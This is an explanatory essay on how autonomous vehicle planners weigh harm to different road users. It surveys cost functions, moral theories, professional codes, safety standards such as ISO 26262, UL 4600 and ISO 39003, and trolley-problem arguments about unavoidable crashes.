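# Ethical frameworks for the decisions of autonomous vehicles, and when to settle them

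## How an autonomous vehicle chooses a path, and where moral questions enter

An autonomous vehicle performs the whole driving task itself, at least within set conditions. It steers, brakes, accelerates, monitors the road, and chooses when to change lanes or give way. Regulators call the hardware and software that do this an automated driving system (ADS). Since the mid-2010s, philosophers, engineers, lawyers and psychologists have argued over how such a system should treat the people it may hurt.

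The best-known part of that debate concerns unavoidable crashes, in which every available manoeuvre ends in a collision. Writers often compare these to the trolley problem, a thought experiment about diverting a runaway tram from five people towards one. A larger but less dramatic part concerns ordinary driving. A car that moves half a metre sideways to give a cyclist room also moves that much closer to oncoming traffic. Someone has to decide, deliberately or by default, how to weigh the risk to the cyclist against the risk of a head-on collision.

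### Levels of automation, and the fleets in service

SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. At level 0, a person does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. At level 1, the car gives sustained help with either steering or speed, as in adaptive cruise control. At level 2, it helps with both at once, but the driver must still watch the road the whole time. The biggest change is at level 3, where the automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving under stated conditions and a person must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, no one needs to be ready to take over. If a part fails or the vehicle reaches the limits of the area, weather or road type it was designed for, the ADS brings it to a safe stop by itself. A level 5 vehicle would have no such limits,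 but no company runs one.

The robotaxis now in service are level 4. Alphabet's Waymo had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It operates in 15 US cities. It gave 15 million rides in 2025 and was giving more than 400,000 a week by February 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In September, it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

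Chinese companies run fleets of similar size. Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and aims for 3,500 by the end of the year, according to its Hong Kong stock exchange filing, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles across 13 countries at the end of July, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行* (2026). *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu, drove about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter and covers 30 cities, a figure that does not separate paid driverless service from testing. Europe is at an earlier stage. Pony AI began driverless trial rides for invited passengers in Zagreb in September, and Waymo has named Munich for 2027, according to Dina's *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (2026).

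In the California data for the third quarter, Waymo's cars had no rider aboard on 47.9% of the miles they drove, so everyone they could have hurt on those miles was outside the car. Waymo's staff assisted cars remotely 161,824 times that quarter, or about four times per hundred rides by Hubbard's calculation. A remote worker can help a car that has stopped at a blocked lane but can do very little in the half second before a collision, and a passenger in the back seat can do nothing. What the car does in that half second follows from choices its designers made months earlier.

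### From sensors to a path

In the traditional design, the ADS works in stages. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) collect raw data. Perception software turns the data into a list of objects, each with a type, a position, a speed and a margin of error. Prediction software then estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible futures with a probability for each. For example, a cyclist will probably ride straight on, but may swing out around a pothole. The planner uses these forecasts to choose the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, and a controller converts the path into steering and braking. The cycle repeats several times a second, so the car can revise its plan as the forecasts change.

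The stages before planning can determine who gets hurt before the planner weighs any harms, though moral discussion tends to focus on the planner. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. It never correctly predicted her path. A better rule for distributing harm would not have helped, because the planner lacked the information needed to apply it.

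### How a planner scores paths

Given decent forecasts, a typical planner generates many candidate paths, perhaps hundreds. It first throws out those that break a hard constraint: the tyres could not hold the curve, or the path runs through a space that another road user will occupy. It then scores the survivors with a cost function, a formula that turns each path into a single number, and chooses the path with the lowest score. A simple version looks like this:

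cost = w₁ × delay + w₂ × discomfort + w₃ × distance from lane centre + w₄ × danger

Each w is a weight, a number that sets how much its term counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that a van stands half across the car's lane and someone may step out from behind it. Driving past at normal speed causes no delay and scores 3 on danger. Creeping past takes 4 extra seconds and scores 1. Each second of delay adds 1 point, and we ignore the other terms. If the weight on danger is 1, the fast path totals 3 points and the slow path 5, so the car takes the lower total and drives past at normal speed. If the weight is 3, the fast path totals 9 and the slow path 7, so the car creeps. The switch comes at a weight of 2. The road is the same in both cases, so the car's choice depends on how much the designers will delay a passenger to make a stranger safer.

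Engineers may never discuss that rate in moral terms. They may tune the weights by hand until the car drives smoothly and safely in simulation and on the road, or they may fit the weights to recordings of human drivers, in which case the car inherits those drivers' exchange rate. Many planners contain no term for injury and instead use stand-ins, such as the gap to the nearest object or the time left before two paths cross. A designer who asks for a gap of 1.5 metres beside a cyclist and half a metre beside a parked car has still made a judgment about what matters more, though few people would object to it.

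The difference between a constraint and a weight also has a moral side. A planner can override a weighted consideration if doing so avoids enough delay or discomfort, but it treats a constraint as a prohibition that no such benefit can override. When every path breaks a constraint, as happens in an unavoidable crash, the planner needs a fallback. A common one is to brake as hard as possible while staying in lane.

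### Systems that learn to drive end to end

A newer approach replaces some or all of these stages with one large neural network that takes in sensor data and outputs a path or a steering command. Engineers usually train such a network to imitate recorded human driving. They may then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the network drives in simulation and a reward formula scores the results. Pony AI describes using reinforcement learning for its own driving software, and argues that only this method can take the software past the limits of human driving data and enable it to handle rare dangerous situations.

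When a car driven by an end-to-end network passes a cyclist, the gap it leaves reflects a trade-off between the cyclist's safety and the passenger's time. An inspector can't find that trade-off in a line of code, and none of the network's millions or billions of numerical weights represents delay or danger on its own. Someone has to infer the trade-off by running the system through many test situations and measuring what it does.

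Designers keep some control over a learned system because they choose which recordings to train on and set the weights in any reward formula. But the trained network may not make the trade-offs those weights specify, particularly in situations that were rare in training, such as serious collisions. Some companies therefore combine a learned system that proposes paths with a separate layer of written rules that can reject them. The rules show which paths the designers have forbidden, but not how the network ranks the rest.

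### Risk, and when lowering it becomes a trade-off

Most of what a planner handles is the chance of harm, since actual collisions are uncommon: Waymo reported six per million miles in California in the third quarter, by Hubbard's figures, on a count that includes any contact however slight. The standard measure for such chances is risk, the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the harm it would do to a given person. In symbols, for person i:

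Rᵢ = pᵢ × hᵢ

Here p is the probability and h the severity. Higher speed raises both, because it leaves less time to react and because impact energy grows with the square of the speed. Severity also depends heavily on who is hit. Vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, have no vehicle body around them and may die in an impact that would only bruise a car's occupant.

Multiplying probability by severity can hide differences that matter to people. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an injury of severity 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of an injury of severity 1,000 both give a risk of 0.001, although many people would not regard a small chance of a bruise and a much smaller chance of death as equivalent. Severity is also hard to quantify. Crash researchers grade injuries on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, from 1 for minor to 6 for injuries beyond treatment, but this scale only ranks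 them, so a grade 4 injury is not necessarily twice as bad as a grade 2. Anyone who wants to multiply and add severities needs another scale, which depends partly on a judgement about what makes an injury bad.

Risk in this sense is always the risk to a particular person. Adding several people's risks into a total is a further step, which some moral theories reject. That step is often unnecessary, as when a car slows down outside a school, which lowers the risk to nearly everyone and only makes the trip longer. A harm trade-off is a choice in which lowering the harm or risk to one person raises it for another. The designer must then ask whose risk to lower.

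### Four moral theories

Philosophers who write about such trade-offs mostly draw on four traditions. In consequentialism, the right action is the one with the best overall outcome. In utilitarianism, its most familiar form, the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare, counting everyone's welfare equally.

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce a better result. Immanuel Kant, its central figure, argued that one must never treat a person merely as a means to someone else's ends.

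In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would agree on for their society if they did not know who in it they would be. He argued that they would look first to the position of the worst-off. Some writers on autonomous vehicles have taken from this the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst-off person fares best.

Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, starts from character and asks what a patient person with good judgement would do in the circumstances. It offers no formula, and when a machine is driving, it is not obvious whether the character that matters is the vehicle's or its builders'.

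A planner needs a decision rule, which is narrower than a theory and exact enough to pick one action from a set of options. Maximin, which picks the option where the worst-off person fares best, is a decision rule once someone has defined "fares best." "Respect persons" is too general to be one, and deriving a decision rule from it takes a good deal of argument.

### An overtaking example

We can compare the proposed rules using a small example. An autonomous car with one passenger is about to overtake a cyclist on a two-way road while another car, carrying only its driver, approaches from the opposite direction. The planner has two paths left. Option A passes close to the cyclist, and Option B swings wide, towards the oncoming car. The table gives the expected harm to each person, in arbitrary units per million passes.

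| Option | Passenger | Cyclist | Oncoming driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close to the cyclist | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B: wide | 2 | 1 | 3 |

The numbers are invented. If the car made this pass a million times under the same conditions, option A would do five units of harm to cyclists and none to anyone else. Switching from A to B reduces harm to cyclists by four units but adds two for passengers and three for oncoming drivers. The zeros are a simplification, since every real pass carries some risk for everyone involved.

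A real car could also wait behind the cyclist until the road is clear, but the example omits that option to isolate the trade-off. The table also omits several facts that some readers will consider decisive: only the passenger gains from the overtaking, the cyclist has no vehicle body for protection, and the oncoming driver has no part in the manoeuvre. The proposed principles differ on whether a planner should take account of any of these facts or only of the six numbers.

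## Whether engineering has a shared ethical framework for machine decisions

Suppose two companies each program the overtaking manoeuvre just described. One chooses option A, which passes close to the cyclist, and the other chooses option B, which swings wide towards the oncoming car. If engineers had a shared ethical framework, they might show that one company had made a mistake. That depends on what "shared framework" means, and people use the phrase in at least four ways.

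The least demanding kind of shared framework is a set of common values. Both companies agree that lives matter more than punctuality and that a car should treat people fairly. They can still choose differently, because neither value determines how to weigh risk to a cyclist against risk to a driver.

A common procedure goes further by requiring both companies to list the people at risk, write down which considerations they put first and why, and check that the finished car drives accordingly. An outsider can then see how each company reached its choice, but the choices may still differ.

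If two companies use the same decision rule and the same estimates of harm, they must reach the same decision. For example, the rule "choose the lowest total harm" leads both to option A, which causes 5 units of harm, compared with 6 for the alternative.

The most demanding meaning of a shared framework is a binding rule that an authority can enforce by checking whether a car follows it and keeping the car off the road if it doesn't. Even such a rule may not settle whose risk comes first. A government might require every company to follow a procedure but leave the outcome to them. Conversely, a whole industry might follow one decision rule that no law requires.

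Engineers in late 2026 broadly agree on values and can choose from several similar published procedures, but they have no common decision rule for harm trade-offs. The closest thing to one is in ISO 39003, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization. Some safety rules are binding, including the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

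### Professional codes and IEEE 7000

Two of the best-known codes of ethics for people who build software and electronics come from IEEE, a professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, and ACM, its counterpart in computing. IEEE's members agree to put the safety, health and welfare of the public first. ACM's members agree to avoid harm and, where harm is an intended part of a system, to ensure that it is justified and as small as possible. "As small as possible" could mean minimising either the total harm or the largest share that falls on any one person, and the answer in the overtaking example depends on which of these the engineer chooses.

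The codes also govern the conduct of people, and honest, careful people may still build a car with a questionable cost function. In *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Menon and Alexander separate "engineering ethics", the professional principles that developers follow, from "implemented ethics", the ethics built into the vehicle's behaviour. Their example of a professional code is the Royal Academy of Engineering's, which includes honesty, accuracy, rigour and respect for the law. They point out that such principles don't by themselves constrain how the resulting system behaves, though an engineer who follows them should at least refuse to build something that violates basic human rights.

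IEEE 7000, published in 2021, is closer to what a design team needs because it sets out a process for turning ethical concerns into design requirements. The team describes how people will use the system and whom it will affect. It then identifies the values the system could promote or damage, applying utilitarian, duty-based and virtue ethics in turn. It ranks those values, derives requirements from them, and records which value each requirement comes from.

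For the overtaking car, the team would list the passenger, the cyclist and the oncoming driver, and would probably include bodily safety and fairness among the values. A team that ranked fairness to unprotected people first might require a wide gap beside cyclists, while one that cared most about the total number of injuries might not. Both could follow IEEE 7000, because the standard leaves the ranking to the organisation and gives no specific guidance on designing the algorithms.

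### The general safety standards

Carmakers already work to detailed safety standards, but the oldest relevant one, ISO 26262, depends on a moral framework that it doesn't contain. The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that it defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". An engineer has to look elsewhere to find out what those concepts imply for a choice between protecting a cyclist and protecting an oncoming driver.

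In practice, engineers identify hazards one at a time. They rate each by the severity of the harm, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it, though the last rating is awkward to apply when there is no driver aboard. They then reduce the risk until it no longer counts as unreasonable. Koopman and Widen note that nothing explicitly requires engineers to examine how the risks from unrelated hazards relate to one another, or to calculate the net risk of the whole vehicle. A harm trade-off is one such relationship. Clipping the cyclist and hitting the oncoming car are separate hazards, and a company could bring both below the threshold for unreasonable risk with either overtaking path.

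ISO 26262 also covers only harm from malfunctions, and a car that passes close to cyclists by design is not malfunctioning. The companion standard ISO 21448 covers dangers that remain when nothing has broken, such as a sensor with too short a range or a specification that omitted a situation. It would also cover a badly chosen passing distance. But ISO 21448 takes its definition of safety from ISO 26262, so engineers must still judge how close is too close by society's moral concepts.

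UL 4600, from the US standards organisation UL, applies specifically to vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. Its central requirement is a safety case, which UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. This standard does look at the vehicle as a whole, strongly recommends adding up its risks, and counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses. But Koopman and Widen observe that the company that writes the safety case decides what "safe" means in it. UL states that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no requirements for "any ethical aspects of product behavior".

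Many companies use a simpler test, positive risk balance, which requires an autonomous vehicle to do less harm overall than human drivers do. Koopman and Widen trace one version to a German government report that paired it with other restrictions, including a ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics. Industry discussion tends to mention the balance and omit the restrictions, and Waymo and its then rival Cruise both made the balance their main public argument for safety. A fair human baseline is difficult to work out. The test also can't be used to choose between our two companies, since a fleet that always took option A and one that always took option B might both do less harm than human drivers.

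### The ethics assurance case

Menon and Alexander tried to supply the step that these standards leave out. They start from the UK legal duty to reduce a system's overall risk as low as reasonably practicable. Several designs can meet that duty while spreading the risk differently, so a developer who picks one has decided who will bear more of it. Engineers have traditionally had nowhere to record the moral reasons for such a choice, and the ethics assurance case gives them a place to do so. Like a safety case, it is a set of claims, each with evidence and an argument that the evidence is good enough.

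The developer first shows that its engineers follow a professional code. It then states the ethics it wants the vehicle to have, and argues that these fit the law and the social expectations of the place where the vehicle will drive. People may expect a car to behave differently outside a school than on a motorway.

The next step is a "risk profile", a written policy on which risks may rise so that others can fall. The goal of one profile from Menon's earlier work is to reduce every risk by the same amount, and the goal of another is to bring every risk down to the same level. The developer turns the profile into design requirements and tests the vehicle against them. After release, the developer watches for behaviour that conflicts with the stated ethics, which is a real possibility if the software keeps learning. If the developer finds any, it goes back and reconsiders what people expect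 of the vehicle.

Our two companies can choose different options and still each produce a complete and well-supported ethics assurance case. The first adopts the profile "a cyclist must never bear more risk than anyone in a car". This rules out option A, which gives the cyclist 5 units of risk and everyone else none, but allows option B, which gives the cyclist 1 unit and the others 2 and 3. The company writes a minimum passing distance into the requirements and runs a few thousand simulated overtakings as evidence. The second company adopts "lowest total harm", chooses option A, and tests that choice equally well.

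Menon and Alexander intended this. Their framework requires compliance with human rights law but recommends no ethical principles of its own. The claim about social expectations might rule out one of the two profiles, but only where the public has a settled view about cyclists. They insist that a developer that has put passengers' safety ahead of pedestrians' should tell both groups, because people can't consent to a risk they don't know about. They left a trial on a real system to later work, so their paper can't show how well the method works on a planner with thousands of such choices.

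### ISO 39003, from purpose to driving rules

In *Case Study 3*, Dorn describes the development of a standard by ISO's committee on road traffic safety, of which she is a member. By her account, the standard was meant to cover a method for identifying ethical aspects of driving, the aspects themselves, and possible outcomes of the decisions. She says the committee produced nine working drafts between October 2019 and January 2022. ISO published the result in July 2023.

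ISO observes in the introduction to its document that no international standard addressed driving policy and ethical behaviour in general. IEEE had published IEEE 2846 in 2022, but that standard covers the narrower subject of what a car may assume about other road users' movements. ISO also describes its document as a framework for developing a future standard, which is more modest than the title suggests.

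The framework is a chain that starts with a purpose, to make road traffic safer, and ends with what the car does on the road. The levels between are, from top to bottom, values, principles, maxims (short general rules of conduct) and "driving action policies", which constrain the planner directly.

The values behind a lane change include fairness and safety, and the principles include cooperation with other road users and a rule against taking space that belongs to someone else. These lead to the maxim that one should minimise one's impact on other people, the public space and the environment. The resulting policy lets the car change lanes only into an empty gap and only where this has no dangerous consequences. If the car needs an exit and can't find such a gap, a looser policy lets it use a partly empty one, provided that the cars around it hardly have to change speed. If that is also impossible,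 the car should miss its exit and find another way.

ISO takes its values from the United Nations. It drops peace as irrelevant to transport, adds privacy and sustainability, and ranks the seven values that result. Human dignity comes first, freedom of movement and decision second, fairness third, social progress fourth, and safety fifth. The low rank of safety is odd in a document whose purpose is safety. ISO gives no guidance on how to use the ranking when two values conflict.

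The eleven principles include do no harm, do good, justice and autonomy from medical ethics, and explicability from AI ethics. Some of the others are less familiar, including the one ISO treats as central, that people are only guests on earth. ISO's example is a car that slows slightly at an empty pedestrian crossing as a sign of reverence for what the crossing means.

ISO defines a driving action policy as an algorithmic statement that must be true before the car acts. In a planner, it would be a hard constraint. The lane-change policy could serve as one once someone put numbers on "gap" and "hardly". It is hard to see how a programmer would do the same for the policy that a car should acknowledge and respect "every entity in the road space".

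### The eight checks on a maxim

ISO recommends testing every maxim before deriving a policy from it. The method adapts Kant's idea that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. Each maxim has three parts: an action, the conditions for it, and its purpose. The table applies the eight checks to a maxim based on ISO's example of a car that jumps a queue: "Pull in ahead of a waiting car, when its driver will probably brake, in order to arrive sooner."

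| Check | Result for the queue-jumping maxim |
|---|---|
| Does it undermine what it depends on? | Yes. If every car did it, there would be no orderly queue to jump. |
| Does it exploit other people's predictable behaviour? | Yes. It works only because the other driver brakes. |
| Would universal use make the roads lawless or unpleasant? | Yes. |
| Does it contradict another maxim? | Yes. Other maxims tell the car to avoid conflict and to minimise its impact on others. |
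| Does it contradict the values or principles? | Yes. The principle against taking others' space rules out cutting in. |
| Could it be an obligation for everyone in all foreseeable situations? | No. On ice, the other driver might brake and still hit the car. |
| Would the driver accept it with the roles reversed? | Presumably not. |
| Does it reflect how a responsible and considerate person behaves? | No. |

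The method works well here. It would also identify the problem with a planner that inches towards pedestrians to make them step back. In these cases, one party gains by imposing on another, and a written reason to refuse could help a company under commercial pressure to save its passengers time.

A maxim for option B could be "Move towards oncoming traffic, when passing a cyclist, in order to give the cyclist room." It doesn't undermine itself or make the roads lawless. With the roles reversed, the cyclist would accept it, but the oncoming driver might not. If the maxim recommended option A instead, the driver would accept it and the cyclist might not. The check refers to the road users who bear the consequences, which here includes both of them, and ISO doesn't explain what to do when they disagree.

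Elsewhere, the ISO guidance says that when the planner is uncertain about overtaking, it is best to stay in lane and accept a longer journey, an option the example left out. Most people would probably agree. If A and B were the only choices, though, a designer would find support for either in the guidance. A car should not enter a vulnerable road user's space in a way that feels unsafe, which counts against A. It should also not take unnecessary action that makes others slow down or swerve, which counts against B if the oncoming driver has to react.

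### Its rules for unavoidable collisions

For unavoidable crashes, ISO comes much closer to a common decision rule. The car should protect human life first, even if that means damaging property or causing minor injuries. If it must damage one piece of property or another, it should respond to whichever object it detected first. If lives are at stake on both sides, it should decide by the number of lives on each side when those numbers clearly differ. When they are equal or nearly equal, it should respond to the person it detected first. It should ignore age, gender and physical or mental condition. When choosing between lives, it should also ignore whether someone is, for example, a pedestrian.

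ISO borrows "first in, first out" from queuing theory so that a planner commits to avoiding the first person it detects. A planner that keeps recalculating which of two people to avoid may switch back and forth until it has avoided neither. The rule is also simple enough to program and audit.

Protecting people in the order the car detects them is less neutral than it looks, because that order depends on the car's sensors, the light, and who is standing behind a parked van. At night, the car may add someone in dark clothing to its object list a tenth of a second after someone in a reflective jacket, and the person in dark clothing would lose its protection for that reason. A company could reverse the order by choosing a different camera, without anyone having considered the people affected.

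The rule about numbers is also unfinished. ISO gives no threshold for a clear difference, so two engineers could disagree about whether three people against two qualifies. It is also unclear whether they should count people or expected deaths, since "quantitative criteria" could mean either. Suppose one remaining path gives each of two people a 10% chance of death, and the other gives one person a 90% chance. An engineer who counts people would protect the two, while one who counts expected deaths would protect the one, because the first path has 0.2 expected deaths and the second has 0.9.

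ISO would allow a car to be damaged to protect others, but would not allow it to risk the lives of the people inside. If a car could avoid five pedestrians only by hitting a wall and endangering one passenger, this restriction would favour the passenger even though more pedestrians were at risk. A designer could interpret the restriction as an exception to protecting the greater number, but ISO does not describe it as one.

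### Conflicts within the standard

The scope clause limits ISO 39003 to level 5 vehicles, so the standard doesn't cover today's level 4 robotaxis. It lists such vehicles among the external factors that a level 5 car must cope with. A robotaxi company could still use the guidance, but it would be doing so outside the standard's scope.

In the same clause, ISO states that the document gives no guidance on the desired outcomes of ethical decisions or on methodology. But the rules for unavoidable collisions are plainly guidance on outcomes, and the eight checks are a method. A later passage even states that the document "provides a methodology". The scope clause therefore excludes two of the three aims that Dorn lists, although other parts of the document address both. A company could quote either the clause or those other parts in its defence.

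A more serious conflict is over whether a car may break traffic law. Policy DR12 tells a car to limit harm to other road users even if that means breaking the law. It would let the car cross a solid centre line into an empty lane, for example, if that were the only way round a child who had run into the road. ISO derives this policy from maxim M7, "One must act in a way that is unsurprising to others," but a note attached to the maxim says that unlawful acts would be unforeseeable and should therefore not be allowed. The same note accompanies the policy on making way for emergency vehicles, which also allows a car to break traffic law.

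An editor could fix this by deleting the note. The policy fits the maxim well enough without it, since few people would be surprised to see a car cross an empty lane to avoid a child. A later chapter on exceptions supports that reading, since it accepts that a car might cross a red light for an emergency vehicle. But a programmer working from the published text has to choose which sentence to follow.

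The text also has smaller faults. Two different policies carry the label DR10, and one passage refers to a maxim M4 that appears nowhere else. A sample action plan in an annex treats people and objects as equal and decides the outcome by order of appearance, which contradicts both the priority of life over property and the rule about numbers. ISO describes the plan as deliberately simplistic, a way to get started.

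Even without these conflicts, the standard would not give two companies the same rule. ISO lets each user choose other values and principles, and accepts that producers in different cultures will write different maxims and keep some of them secret. It warns against a lack of harmony between producers, because cars that behave differently would confuse other road users, but the freedom it grants makes such differences likely. ISO also allows much more secrecy than Menon and Alexander, who demand that developers publish their trade-offs.

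### Adoption and enforcement

National standards bodies have adopted ISO 39003, meaning that they have added the text to their catalogues. Adoption does not oblige carmakers to use it. BSI's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), the British edition, is aimed at manufacturers, suppliers, operators and government. SIS's *Vägtrafiksäkerhet* (2023), the Swedish edition, has identical content and is still in force.

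Dorn expected the standard to give manufacturers a way to declare formally that they comply, but public declarations are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that nobody uses the standard, since a company can follow it without announcing it. Without declarations, though, passengers and cyclists can't currently tell which companies do. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research, standards and regulation, cites ISO 39003, so researchers at least know it exists.

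A declaration would prove little anyway, because ISO lets companies certify themselves. It recommends an ethics assessment "where appropriate and desirable", which the company's own staff may carry out as long as they explain how independent they are. The assessors may judge the car by a different ethical framework from the one its designers used, and may report in words, numbers or diagrams. ISO tells them to be clear about weaknesses but recommends that the overall tone be "one of encouragement".

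Voluntary standards sometimes come to matter in court. A court deciding whether a manufacturer took reasonable care may consider what the industry's standards recommend, and those recommendations carry more weight if most of the industry follows them. In the case of the child and the centre line, a judge would find support for both sides in ISO 39003.

### Whether existing safety engineering is enough

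Several researchers agree with ISO that something is missing, though they differ about what. Holstein, Dodig-Crnkovic and Pelliccione (2021), in *Steps Towards Real-world Ethics for Self-driving Cars*, call the field a "policy vacuum", a situation for which people have neither experience nor settled rules. Koopman and Widen argue more narrowly that existing standards only partly address the legal and ethical demands on driverless vehicles. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) locates the gap in ordinary driving. Current benchmarks cover emergencies such as a car cutting in sharply, where braking like a skilled driver is good for everyone involved, but they give little help when road users' interests conflict.

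Outright arguments that safety engineering needs no addition are harder to find, and the closest one is about crashes. Holstein and colleagues reject the trolley problem as a guide to design, and cite Johansson and Nilsson's point that a self-driving car should never be as unprepared as that problem supposes. It should use early information about the road and its own condition to adjust its driving, so that it seldom runs out of good options. A car that drives slowly past the parked van doesn't need a rule for choosing between two pedestrians. But Holstein and colleagues also find ethical choices throughout development, such as when a company fits a cheaper sensor although a more expensive one would improve the car's decisions, and they don't conclude that today's standards are enough.

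The argument from preparation is a good reason to spend more effort on braking distances than on dilemmas, but it doesn't remove trade-offs, because caution can itself move risk from one person to another. Koopman and Widen describe robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped in situations they couldn't handle safely. Stopping lowers the chance of a crash nearby but can block a fire engine. The city's fire department reported 74 cases of interference with emergency work. None definitively led to an injury, but each risked delaying crews or took up their attention. Eleven were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district with some of the heaviest demand for emergency services in the country. A designer who sets how long a car may stay stopped is weighing the safety of the people around it against that of someone waiting for an ambulance several streets away, and none of these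 standards specifies how much weight each should get.

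## The unavoidable crash as a moral dilemma

The British philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the runaway tram in 1967, in an article about abortion. Its driver can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on the track ahead and one man on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it takes. Most people think the driver may steer towards the one man. Foot compared the driver with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing and executing an innocent man. The judge would also kill one person to save five, but most people think he must not do it.

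Foot explained the difference by separating negative duties, which are duties not to harm people, from positive duties to help them. She held that negative duties are stricter. The driver will kill somebody on either track, so he must breach a negative duty and may choose the smaller breach. The judge would breach a negative duty in order to fulfil a positive one.

Judith Jarvis Thomson, an American philosopher, then found a case that doesn't fit Foot's account. A bystander sees the tram coming and can pull a switch that diverts it. If she does nothing, she lets five people die, and if she pulls the switch, she kills one. Foot's account implies that she should not pull it, but Thomson thought she was allowed to. Thomson also thought it would be wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the tram with his body, even though this would also kill one person and save five. Strictly speaking,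 the trolley problem is the task of explaining why these verdicts differ. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, cites a study in which about 90% of people accepted pulling the switch and about 10% accepted pushing the man. No explanation has won general agreement, and in 2008 Thomson concluded that the bystander may not pull the switch after all.

Writers on autonomous vehicles began to adapt these cases in the 2010s. The philosopher Patrick Lin imagined a car that must hit either an eight-year-old girl or an 80-year-old grandmother. *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) adapts a case from the transport researcher Noah Goodall, in which a bus swerves into the lane of a car crossing a two-lane bridge. The car can brake and hit the bus, or steer into the side of the bridge.

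In Jason Millar's tunnel problem, from 2014, a car on a single-lane mountain road is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child runs out, trips and falls in the lane. The car can hit the child, or steer into the wall beside the tunnel and kill its passenger. Millar asks both what the car should do and who should decide, and he doubts that an engineer has the authority to decide for the passenger.

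*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes a further case, in which a heavy truck leaves its lane and heads straight for a car with five passengers. A head-on collision would kill all five. The car can save them by swerving onto the pavement, but it would kill an elderly man walking there.

Foot and Thomson compared pairs of cases to find out what made the verdicts differ. Writers on autonomous vehicles more often present one case and ask for the verdict, as if a designer could then program it.

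### The argument from unavoidable crashes

The reason for asking is an argument that Nyholm and Smids draw from Goodall and Lin. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Some crashes are unavoidable, even for a vehicle whose sensors and software work perfectly.
2. In some of those crashes, the software selects among outcomes.
3. That selection distributes harm among people.
4. Anyone who designs a system that distributes harm needs a justified rule for doing it.

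Nyholm and Smids accept the conclusion that designers need a justified rule for unavoidable crashes, although they later reject the comparison with trams. In their view, a company that plans no response to such crashes knowingly gives up its responsibility to try to control what happens in traffic.

Basic physics supports the claim that some crashes are unavoidable. On a dry road, hard braking slows a car by roughly 8 metres per second every second. At 50 km/h, a car needs about 12 metres to stop, even if the brakes act instantly. If a child steps out 8 metres ahead, the car will still be doing about 29 km/h when it reaches her, and better software can't change that. At 40 km/h, though, the same car would stop in 7.7 metres, so this crash is unavoidable only because of the speed the planner set a few seconds earlier. Other crashes would still be unavoidable, since a car can't drive everywhere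 slowly enough to stop for anything that might appear, and another driver can hit a car that is standing still. But the choice of speed was also a moral choice, and it may have mattered more than anything the car could do in the last 8 metres.

### Whether the car has a choice to make

The claim that software selects among outcomes is more doubtful. In a real dilemma, the car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to determine who is harmed. Keeling reports the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's argument that these conditions seldom occur together. In the tunnel case, a car going slowly enough to steer accurately would probably injure its passenger against the wall without killing him. The choice is then between a child's life and a passenger's injuries, which most people would find easier. A car going fast enough to kill its passenger may not have time to carry out a choice.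 Similarly, a mechanical failure bad enough to make a crash unavoidable may also disable the steering. Himmelreich presents this as a worry, not a proof, because a car can lose its brakes but keep its steering.

The example of the child shows how little a swerve can achieve. A tyre has limited grip to share between turning and braking. The two forces act at right angles, so in the simplest model a tyre that uses 60% of its grip to turn has 80% left for braking. Over the same 8 metres, the car would move about 1.1 metres sideways, barely enough to clear someone in the middle of its path. It would still be travelling at about 34 km/h, compared with 29 km/h if it braked in a straight line, so it would hit anyone in its way with about 40% more energy. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem Using Risk Theory* (Davnall, 2019) concludes from the physics of tyres and how little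 the car can know that braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving in a trolley-style dilemma.

The car would also have to recognise the dilemma. De Freitas and colleagues, in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), doubt that such situations occur on real roads, and that a car could confidently identify one or act on it. They call arguments from these dilemmas too contrived for practical use and want engineers and policymakers to ignore them. Hölzer supports the point about recognition, since current systems can't reliably detect a person's age, gender or social status, and can't always count the people in front of them. A car facing Lin's choice might register only two pedestrians of different heights.

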